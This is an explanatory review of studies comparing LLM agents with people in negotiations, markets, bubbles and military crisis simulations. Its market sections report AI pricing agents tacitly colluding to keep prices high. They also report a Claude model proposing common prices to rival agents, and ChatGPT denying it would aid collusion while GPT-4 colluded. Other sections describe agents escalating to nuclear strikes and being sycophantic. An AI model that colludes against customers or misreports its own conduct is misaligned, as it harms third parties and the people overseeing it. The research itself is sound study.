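In the games covered so far, each agent chose only an amount or one of two options. Treaty talks and business deals also involve offers, refusals and arguments, which give a polite assistant more chances to be too agreeable. They also allow a more direct test of whether post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models worse stand-ins for people. Researchers can check whether the same model predicts people's behavior better before or after that stage.

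### 120 models before and after post-training

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of games, all lasting several rounds:

- **Bargaining (1,788 decisions).** Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which in most versions loses value with every round that passes without a deal.
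- **Negotiation (1,182).** A buyer and a seller take turns naming a price for something they value differently. Either can accept, refuse, or leave and trade elsewhere for no gain.
- **Persuasion (3,180).** Over 20 rounds, a seller describes products of varying quality, and a buyer decides whether to buy each one. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has reason to be suspicious.
- **Repeated matrix games (3,900).** These are the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game that 195 people played against GPT-4 for Akata and colleagues.

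In the first three games, people also faced a language model, but it had a human name and nobody told them what it was.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and history of a game, stopped the prompt just before the person's decision, and recorded the probabilities for the next word. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant words. Its predicted chance of acceptance is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60%. Because this method doesn't sample an answer, the result doesn't depend on temperature or chance.

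For each model, they calculated the correlation between these predicted chances and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. Whichever model in a pair had the higher correlation won:

| Game | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

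These are 235 of 480 possible comparisons, because Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model put too much probability on irrelevant words or in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3. With every pair included, the base models still won 380 to 100. They also won about five to one when both versions received identical text, so the format of the prompt doesn't explain the result.

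Even the best base models did not predict bargaining decisions well. Their correlation with people's decisions reached about 0.45, which corresponds to a fifth of the variation. Many post-trained models were close to zero, and some were negative. Meta's Llama 3 70B went from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after, so the post-trained version tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The gap between base and post-trained versions was wider among larger models. Nobody outside the companies can run this test on the leading closed models, because their base versions are not public.

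In the persuasion game, the base models had a much larger lead when the seller knew each product's quality and could therefore lie about it. The base models won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the quality and 32 to 14 when the seller didn't.

Researchers often try to make a simulated person more realistic by describing their character. Shapira and colleagues tried this in bargaining and negotiation by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same role, such as someone selfish, fair-minded, emotional or inexperienced, or an expert in behavioural economics. Base models won 94% to 96% of the comparisons with every role (100 to 6 with the selfish one), about the same as with no role. These counts show that a role rarely made a post-trained model better than its base version, but not whether it made the post-trained model somewhat better than it was without one.

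### The reversal in one-shot games and first rounds

The post-trained models predicted human choices better than the base models did when there was no history to react to. In 2,416 one-shot matrix games, with about 93,000 human decisions, they won 57 comparisons and lost 14, and they led in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 comparisons and lost 28 at predicting how people choose between two lotteries, where there is no other player.

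The same thing happened within the longer games. Post-trained models won the first round of bargaining 61 to 32 but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but those leads are small enough to be chance. A researcher who validates a simulation on opening moves could therefore pick the version that predicts later moves worse.

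Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models "normative", meaning that they predict how people should act, so their predictions are accurate only where people do act that way. As evidence, they compared the models' predictions for the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'. People's choices were closer to the equilibrium than either, with a correlation of 0.62.

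This explanation uses "normative" to mean both what human raters approve of, which Shapira and colleagues describe as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, and what game theory prescribes. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the two are opposites, because the equilibrium is to defect. A model that moves towards the equilibrium in that game has learned the textbook answer rather than the behaviour raters approve of.

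The one-shot result is also uncertain. A table in the paper's appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model in those games. If those figures are right, neither version could usefully predict people's one-shot choices, so it matters little which one predicted them better. The results for lotteries and first-round bargaining don't have this problem.

### What a correlation can't show

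None of this establishes that post-trained models expect people to accept too much. A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the actual decisions, and it ignores their level. Suppose people accept 20% of stingy offers, 50% of middling ones and 80% of fair ones:

| | Stingy offer | Middling offer | Fair offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 80% |
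| Model B | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Both models correlate perfectly with the human rates, but in a simulation run on model B, stingy offers would succeed three and a half times as often as they do with people. Shapira and colleagues' results are strong evidence of an error in the response, but they can't tell us about the average because the paper doesn't report the average predicted acceptance rate for either version.

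In some of the negotiation games, the seller values the good more than the buyer does, so no price benefits both. If the data from these games showed that post-trained models predicted many acceptances and people made few, that would be a clear sign that the models are too agreeable.

Teo found more direct evidence that post-training raises the average: instruction tuning increased contributions to a public good, though only in one family of models.

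### How preference training could cause it

The proposed mechanism starts with how developers use human judgements. They collect ratings of a model's answers, train a second program to predict those ratings as a reward *r*, and then adjust the model to earn more reward without moving too far from the base version. In the standard method, the ideal result of this adjustment is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(r / β),

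where a small β lets the reward pull the model further from where it started.

Suppose the other side in a negotiation has just broken a promise, and the base model has a 30% chance of retaliating and a 70% chance of forgiving. If raters' preferences give forgiveness one more unit of reward than retaliation and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 94.5%. In a society of 20 such agents, about six would retaliate before training and about one after it. Training therefore raises average cooperation and removes most of the variety in responses, so this mechanism would produce errors in both the average and the spread.

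*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of rated answers, PRISM and UltraFeedback. In both, the preferred answers were more positive in tone and closer in meaning to the prompt than the rejected ones. This supports the idea that ratings reward pleasantness, but replying cheerfully to a user's question is very different from forgiving a broken promise. Bian and colleagues call the link between these preferences and the models' behaviour correlational.

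The narrowing has better support. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments by Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback significantly reduces the diversity of a model's output. They also cite a mathematical argument by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that the standard method for this training inherently favours the majority's preferences.

There is indirect evidence for the last step, that this narrowing makes post-trained models worse at predicting people. Shapira and colleagues reasonably argue that if post-training had simply damaged the models, they would have done worse everywhere, including on lotteries. But they didn't check whether the human choices that post-trained models underrate are the ones raters dislike, such as bluffing and retaliation. Post-training also usually includes both practice on example answers and training on preferences, and comparing the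 first and last versions can't show which one made the predictions worse. Testing a model after each stage would separate their effects.

Post-training does not always make models nicer, since the reasoning models that free-rode in Li and Shirado's public goods games were also post-trained.

### Sycophancy without a user

Anthis and colleagues list sycophancy as one of five main obstacles to simulating people. They define it as optimising outputs for the user's approval so strongly that the simulation becomes less accurate. For example, a sycophantic model may agree with someone who suggests going to a restaurant instead of a movie, and agree just as readily if they suggest the movie instead.

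They think simulations could benefit from efforts to reduce sycophancy, since people generally agree that too much of it makes for a bad assistant. But they consider sycophancy a direct consequence of training models to follow instructions and please people, so they think it may be harder to remove than side effects such as a lack of diversity. None of the simulation studies they reviewed had discussed sycophancy explicitly.

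One recommendation is to ask the model to predict, as an expert, what a person would do instead of playing that person. Shapira and colleagues tried two prompts of this kind, and base models still beat post-trained models, 101 to 5 when the prompt described an expert and 105 to 3 when it asked what a participant had decided.

A society of agents usually has no human user to please, so the argument applies only if a model treats other agents as it would treat a user. This is plausible because their messages reach it in much the same way. If so, agents would give in to one another, and their agreement could build up over a conversation. Two studies of open discussion looked for these effects.

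### Chatrooms that are too harmonious

Bian and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek hold conversations in simulated chatrooms, with each agent playing a different social role. They compared the results with two collections of human conversations, PersonaChat and TopicalChat, which together contain nearly 20,000 dialogues between pairs of paid online workers.

They measured three things that bear on agreement:

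- **Similarity.** A program turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close consecutive messages were. The agents' messages were more alike than people's for every model, and they became more alike as the conversation went on.
- **Tone.** A standard word-based score rated the agents' messages as more positive than people's. The one exception was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which didn't differ significantly from people in TopicalChat.
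- **Disagreement.** The agents used fewer words that express disagreement or negation.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive and less repetitive than the others. This fits the public goods games, where reasoning models contributed less money, although tone and contributions are different behaviours.

The human conversations are an imperfect benchmark because their settings were friendly. The PersonaChat workers played made-up characters and got to know each other, and the TopicalChat workers discussed articles and fun facts. The models sounded even friendlier, but these conversations can't show how agents compare with people whose interests conflict. Similar messages are also weak evidence of agreement, because two people arguing about a tax will both keep talking about the tax. The agents' messages were most alike when they discussed debate topics.

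With Llama 3.1 8B, Bian and colleagues also varied the number of participants from 2 to 32. Different agents' messages became less alike as the group grew from two to four, and more alike after that. The tone became steadily more positive in groups of more than five. They contrast this with real groups, where more people often means more viewpoints, but their human data come only from pairs, so they didn't test this contrast.

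When the models invented the roles, the mix of occupations was also unrealistic. Between 27% and 62% of the characters were professionals, such as engineers and teachers, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as labourers, make up 40% of the world's workforce but at most 6.4% of the characters. A simulated town meeting with this mix would leave out many of the people with the most to object to, even if each agent played its role perfectly.

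### Firm opponents who agree slightly more

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) built agents with different backgrounds and told some to take a firm stance for or against a topic, such as taxes, remote work or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. In a short survey, each agent rated its opinion from 1 to 5 and reported how easily others could change its mind. The agents then discussed the topic in pairs, and another language model rated how far they agreed at the end, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5.

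At first sight the agents behaved sensibly. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. The problems appeared when Mooney and colleagues looked at particular kinds of pairs:

| Kind of pair | What theories of human behaviour predict | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Same opinion, both told to be firm | more agreement | 0.48 points more |
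| Opposite opinions, both told to be firm | less agreement | 0.20 points more |
| Opposite opinions, both hard to persuade | the least agreement | the most agreement among opposed pairs |
| Both strongly dislike the topic | as much agreement as when both like it | 2.6, compared with 4.8 |

The second row is the most relevant to simulated negotiations, because a researcher who finds the agents too agreeable will naturally tell them to stand firm. In this experiment, that instruction slightly backfired, though opposed pairs told to be firm still averaged no more than about 2.1, well on the side of disagreement.

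Only one of the nine models, Llama 3.1 8B, passed this test. A model failed if it didn't show the whole expected pattern, so firmness didn't necessarily increase agreement between opponents in all eight that failed. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the smallest failed even the simple test of agreeing less when their opinions differed more.

No people took part, so the agents are compared with theories from social psychology. The last row of the table may also reflect how the judge scores conversations more than how the agents behave. Two people who complain about the same thing sound negative, and a language-model judge may mistake their complaints for disagreement. Human raters could check this by scoring a sample of the conversations.

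### Do agents close more deals than people?

The simplest sign of excessive agreeableness is a high deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement). Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity of a product and the payment for it, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time.

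People also reach agreement at high rates in similar experiments cited by Liang and Xu, so the models' high rate is not clear evidence of an extreme bias towards agreement. Both sides can usually gain from a deal in this game, so sensible negotiators would agree often. The terms of the deals are more informative. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Because the problem disappeared in more capable models, poor arithmetic is a likelier cause than agreeableness. The strongest models also bargained for longer than the weakest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75.

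In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had LLM agents negotiate supply contracts and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. The agents were more inclined than the people to reach agreement, which made the supply chain as a whole more efficient but may have divided the gains less equally.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three for real money. Each player had different, private values for the colours. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain by trading it at a price in between. Players took turns proposing swaps, which the other two could accept or refuse. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the same games from the same starting positions, in groups made up of copies of the same model.

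In the version with three colours, GPT-4o's groups achieved 62% of the greatest possible joint gain and people's groups achieved 59%, but they traded differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and others often refused. The models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and they proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did. The other agents usually accepted. A researcher who looked only at the joint gain would call GPT-4o a good substitute for people despite these differences.

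Qian and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes, or learned from cooperative training dialogues to avoid friction, but they say the causes remain unclear. A player who gives away chips at a loss may also have miscalculated what they are worth. Either way, the agents' generosity worked because their partners were equally accommodating. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, and they warn that tougher opponents could exploit such agents. Both models are also old.

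Deal rates also seem to depend partly on the opponent. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that most models made more deals with opponents from their own series, and that some secured low prices through unusual moves that would probably have stalled a negotiation with a person. A simulation in which one model plays every party may therefore produce more deals than one that mixes models.

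Agents can also settle at the wrong price without being consistently generous. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a sale settled around $230,000, the midpoint of the range that both sides could accept. Whether buying or selling, GPT-4.1-mini tended towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, which gives the buyer all the gains from the sale. Liang and Xu found that the split also varied by developer. When copies of one model played both sides, buyers kept an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

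There is some direct evidence that agents agree more readily than people, but it comes from a few trading games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such comparisons, reports a broader pattern in which models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. This pattern is too broad to show that models are nicer. In a dictator game, for instance, a model would fit it by giving more than people do, which is fairer, or by giving less, which is closer to the equilibrium of giving nothing.

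### What this means for simulated treaty talks

Treaty talks differ from these games in ways that could make a small bias much more serious. The first is the number of parties. Suppose each real government has an 80% chance of accepting a draft treaty, and the agent representing it has a 95% chance. For one government, the simulation overestimates the chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points. If ten governments decide independently and all must accept, the treaty succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time in reality and 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time in the simulation. Real governments watch one another and revise the draft, so the true gap could be smaller or larger, but requiring unanimity generally magnifies such errors.

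Agents don't always agree in larger groups, however. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), repeated negotiations among several LLM agents ended in agreement only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the conditions, far below the 98.9% that Liang and Xu found with two parties. These lower rates don't show that the agents are realistic, because people might agree even less often in the same negotiations.

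The second difference is that a treaty acceptable to everyone may not exist. In most of the trading games, some deal benefited both sides, so an agent that agreed to nearly everything could look competent. *TERMS Bench*, which tested 13 agents in price negotiations, found that the leading models' deal rates were too high to distinguish the models, although they still differed in how much they gained. A deal rate near 100% doesn't show whether an agent would walk away from a bad treaty. Researchers can test this by including talks in which every possible treaty leaves at least one state worse off than no treaty. If the agents sign anyway, their signatures in the other talks aren't good evidence that real governments would sign.

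The terms of a simulated agreement need checking, as well as whether the agents reach one. If agents reach more agreements but divide the gains less equally, as Kirshner and colleagues found, every country's agent could sign a simulated climate treaty that gives some countries a share of the costs their real governments would refuse. Telling those countries' agents to be tougher may not help, given what happened to the firm opponents in Mooney and colleagues' study. Base models might help, but they have shown an advantage only at predicting individual decisions, and none of these studies used them to run a whole negotiation.

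## Simulated markets: prices, bubbles and collusion

Cooperation between governments on a climate treaty usually benefits outsiders too, but sellers who cooperate to keep prices high do so at their customers' expense. An agent that cooperates too readily would therefore make forecasts too optimistic about treaties and too pessimistic for customers, because it would overestimate the prices they will pay.

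Most of the pricing experiments below use the same simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to make, and each chooses a price every period. At $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. At $1.92, their joint profit is highest, so this is what a monopolist owning both firms would charge. The market's demand function gives these profits per period for a seller choosing between the two prices:

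| | Rival charges $1.92 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| Seller charges $1.47 | 37 | 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers, and their cooperation harms buyers, who are not players in the game. If both sellers move from the competitive to the monopoly price, they sell 73 units instead of 94, and the remaining buyers pay 45 cents more.

Selfish sellers can also keep prices high, so high prices aren't evidence of kindness. If the rival would answer any price cut by charging $1.47 forever, undercutting earns a seller 3 extra once and costs it 12 in every later period. A selfish seller that cares about the future therefore keeps its price up. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have made no agreement.

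### Two sellers that cannot talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It didn't know the demand function or that its rival was a machine, and it couldn't send messages. The researchers prompted it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

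Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they added that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermines profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both. With the second wording, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, they were substantially higher, sometimes above $1.92, and joint profits came close to a monopolist's.

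Agents with either wording said yes every time they were asked whether a lower price would sell more, so they already knew the fact that the second wording supplied. The extra sentence probably worked by drawing their attention to undercutting. Wording also mattered in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

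To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the pricing runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the agents' reasoning about price wars helped keep prices high, but 4 cents is a small part of the gap between their prices and $1.47.

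The result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2, which averaged $1.79 with the first wording in February 2026. But *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* points out that Fish and colleagues compared their agents only with theory. People in the same position might also charge more than $1.47, so the experiment shows that the agents collude, but not that they collude more than people would.

### Adding sellers

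Human experiments provide a rough benchmark. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001, published 2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Pairs colluded somewhat, groups of three tended to produce the competitive amount, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies in which collusion weakened as firms were added, though the effect wasn't always significant.

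In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of LLM sellers in nearly the same market that Fish and colleagues used. They used a 32-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each number of sellers. They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion.

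These percentages understate the collusion in the larger groups, because they all use $1.47 as the competitive price. That figure is correct for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Recalculating both benchmarks from the paper's demand function gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Agents' price above competitive |
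|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price, whereas three people typically compete. With five agents, prices never settled, but even the lowest price in the group, $1.51, was well above the competitive level. Collusion weakens from three sellers to five, as it does with people, but agents start out colluding much more and continue to collude in larger groups.

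The comparison isn't exact, since Huck and colleagues' participants chose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents also chose quantities, along with investments, and groups of five still kept prices above the competitive level in all three runs. The number of periods may also matter. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) found that human groups of two or three who competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods became increasingly collusive over 1,200. Some of the agents' apparent excess collusion could therefore come from comparing long simulations with short experiments.

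### When the sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of sellers that differed from each other. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when both agents were told to value future profits highly, 10% above it when one was told to care only about the current period, and at the competitive level when both were. A general inclination to be nice to the other seller should have kept prices high even then, so the high prices look more like a strategy for earning money. Hiding the rival's past prices from one agent reduced the excess to 7%, and pairing the agent with a simpler learning program reduced it to between 2% and 8%. Pairing it with a smaller language model made almost no difference.

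Even two copies of the same model may compete or collude depending on how sellers connect them to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price each period kept prices high. Agents that received a summary and, every 25 periods, chose a set of probabilities for different prices moved their prices towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

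Firms will probably adjust their agents' set-ups to earn more. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process that rewrote the agents' prompts to raise profits made their collusion more stable. Real agents may also be able to talk to one another. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. One episode can't show that its cooperativeness and its price-fixing are connected, but a model that keeps its promises to other agents could well keep to a price-fixing agreement too.

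### Traders who rarely panic

Simulated buyers and sellers can also be too willing to trade. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used agents to repeat a human experiment by Dulleck and colleagues (2011) in which sellers know more than their customers. About 50% to 60% of human sellers took part in the market, while participation by agents was often close to 100%. Some buyers kept returning even though they earned less on average than they would have by staying out, so a high rate of trade can hide bad deals, as in the bargaining experiments.

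The classic human failure in financial markets is the bubble, in which people pay more than an asset is worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested whether agents do the same. Traders started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 30 rounds. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, traders received 14 units of cash for each share. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average payment of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash. Both people and agents knew the final value.

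In 19 markets with 342 people, the average price was 31.3, more than twice the shares' value of 14, and the highest was 102. Henning and colleagues then ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. Average prices ranged from 13.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18.2 for Grok-2, and no price exceeded 22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed closest to 14. Grok-2's prices rose and crashed much as they did in the human markets, but on a much smaller scale. The agents' strategies also varied less than people's.

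This is a large error in the average, but it has little to do with generosity. The agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings, and most acted sensibly. A regulator who used them to test a rule against bubbles might conclude that the rule worked perfectly, when there would have been hardly any bubbles without it.

### Expecting prices to rise

A simpler kind of experiment isolates the expectations behind bubbles. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a study by Heemeijer and colleagues (2009) with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six participants forecast the next price for 50 periods, and their average forecast largely determines it. There are two versions:

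- **Positive feedback.** High forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy a stock they expect to go up. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5.
- **Negative feedback.** High forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect good prices plant more. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 50.5.

In both versions, the price stays at 60 if everyone forecasts 60. People follow trends only where it makes sense. With positive feedback, a human forecaster who has just seen the price rise by 3 typically adds about 2 to the next forecast, and with negative feedback adds nothing. Both models reproduced this distinction. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people do, while GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly. However, GPT-4's markets settled only when it had access to its reasoning from at least three earlier periods.

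The variety of strategies among the agents was less realistic. With positive feedback, people fell into two groups. One started from the last price and added the trend, while the other also gave weight to their own previous forecasts. None of the agents behaved like the first group. GPT-4's markets also settled quickly at a price slightly above 60, whereas prices in some human markets kept swinging.

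Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 mostly newer models in a related market where human forecasters had produced dramatic bubbles. An asset worth 60 could rise almost to 1,000. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Ten models never produced one. The others did, but their bubbles usually had the wrong shape:

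| | Markets with a bubble | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |

Human bubbles grew slowly and burst fast. Most of the models' bubbles grew about twice as fast as the human ones, and only o3's burst as quickly. The human figures come from six markets, so they are rough. The weakest models didn't extrapolate well enough to create a bubble, and several of the most capable ones calculated that the asset was worth 60 and forecast that price.

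Experiments with mixed groups suggest that better models will not necessarily calm financial markets. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, and bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models produced bubbles when trading with their own copies. Gemini 3 Flash, which always forecast 60 among copies of itself, began to follow the trend when the other five agents were copies of Qwen3-14B. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also found that prices among LLM traders rose above the asset's value and then fell back, in both mixed and single-model markets.

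### What a regulator could use

The most useful application is testing pricing agents that firms plan to deploy. These agents are delegates, so a simulation can directly show whether they tend to raise prices together. The test has to include the real instructions, the data each agent sees and the competitors it will face, since changing any of these can change the outcome. Asking the model whether it would collude can't replace this test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said no, although its underlying model, GPT-4, had kept prices high in their experiments.

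Simulations can also suggest which policies deserve further study. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one seller couldn't see the other's past prices. This finding agrees with economic theory and supports limits on data sharing between competitors. The size of the fall is much less reliable than its direction, because it comes from one model in one artificial market.

Suppose a regulator wants to predict how human managers will set prices after one of four competing firms leaves the market. In Keppo and colleagues' simulation, the price rises from $1.63 to $2.00, or 23%. If people compete whether there are three firms or four, as Huck and colleagues found, the price should rise only from $1.33 to $1.37, or 3%. The simulation would make the firm's exit look far more harmful than the human data suggest. Neither figure accounts for secret price agreements between managers, which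 participants in these human experiments had no chance to make.

A few runs without bubbles are weak evidence of financial stability. In Saxena and colleagues' mixed market, bubbles form in half of all runs, yet three runs in a row would be free of them about 11% of the time. A regulator would need many runs with different mixtures of models, preferably including some with human traders, because people may trade differently once they know that machines are in the market. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites a guessing game, where the best guess depends on what others choose, in which people picked significantly lower numbers against LLMs than against other people.

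## Simulated military crises, where models often escalate

In several military simulations, language-model agents playing nuclear powers arm, threaten and strike first. This is the strongest evidence against treating prosocial bias as a fixed trait, because a general bias towards cooperation should make these agents unusually reluctant to fight. It doesn't prove that models are more warlike than people, since only two of the five studies below compared models with people in the same scenario, and both comparisons gave mixed results.

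### An arms race among eight agents

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. All eight ran on the same model, and each nation loosely resembled a real one. The simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Every day, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu that ranged from trade deals to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone.

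The researchers gave each action points for severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. A nation's escalation score is its total for the day. One act of non-violent escalation outweighs five of de-escalation, so a positive score doesn't mean that most actions were hostile.

These are the results without a starting incident:

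| | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

No model de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, whatever the starting situation. All of them steadily built up their armed forces, though GPT-4 and Claude 2 almost entirely avoided violence.

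GPT-4-Base, which had no post-training, was by far the quickest to use nuclear weapons. It once justified a strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it." This supports the idea that post-training makes models more peaceful, but a model can be more peaceful than its base version and still more aggressive than people. Rivera and colleagues believe, based on other wargames, that people would have been more cautious, but their own simulations had no human players.

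### Experts and students in the same scenarios

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, used human players as well as models. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were harassing an American carrier group. In the first move, the teams set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had killed Chinese crew members, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, in which the model wrote a whole team's discussion and then stated its choices.

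GPT-3.5's rate of choosing an action did not differ significantly from the experts' for 16 of the 21 possible actions. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could easily miss moderate differences, so these counts probably overstate the similarity.

The models were less aggressive than the experts in some choices and more aggressive in others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets, with a person deciding whether to shoot. In the second move, all three were more likely to increase weapons production. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises the study as showing that the models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants", which is too strong. On Lamparth and colleagues' measure of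 aggressiveness, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts when they wrote out a discussion first, and were less aggressive when they didn't. Only GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

The models were also less likely to remain restrained. Expert teams that de-escalated in the first move had a 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The chance was 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

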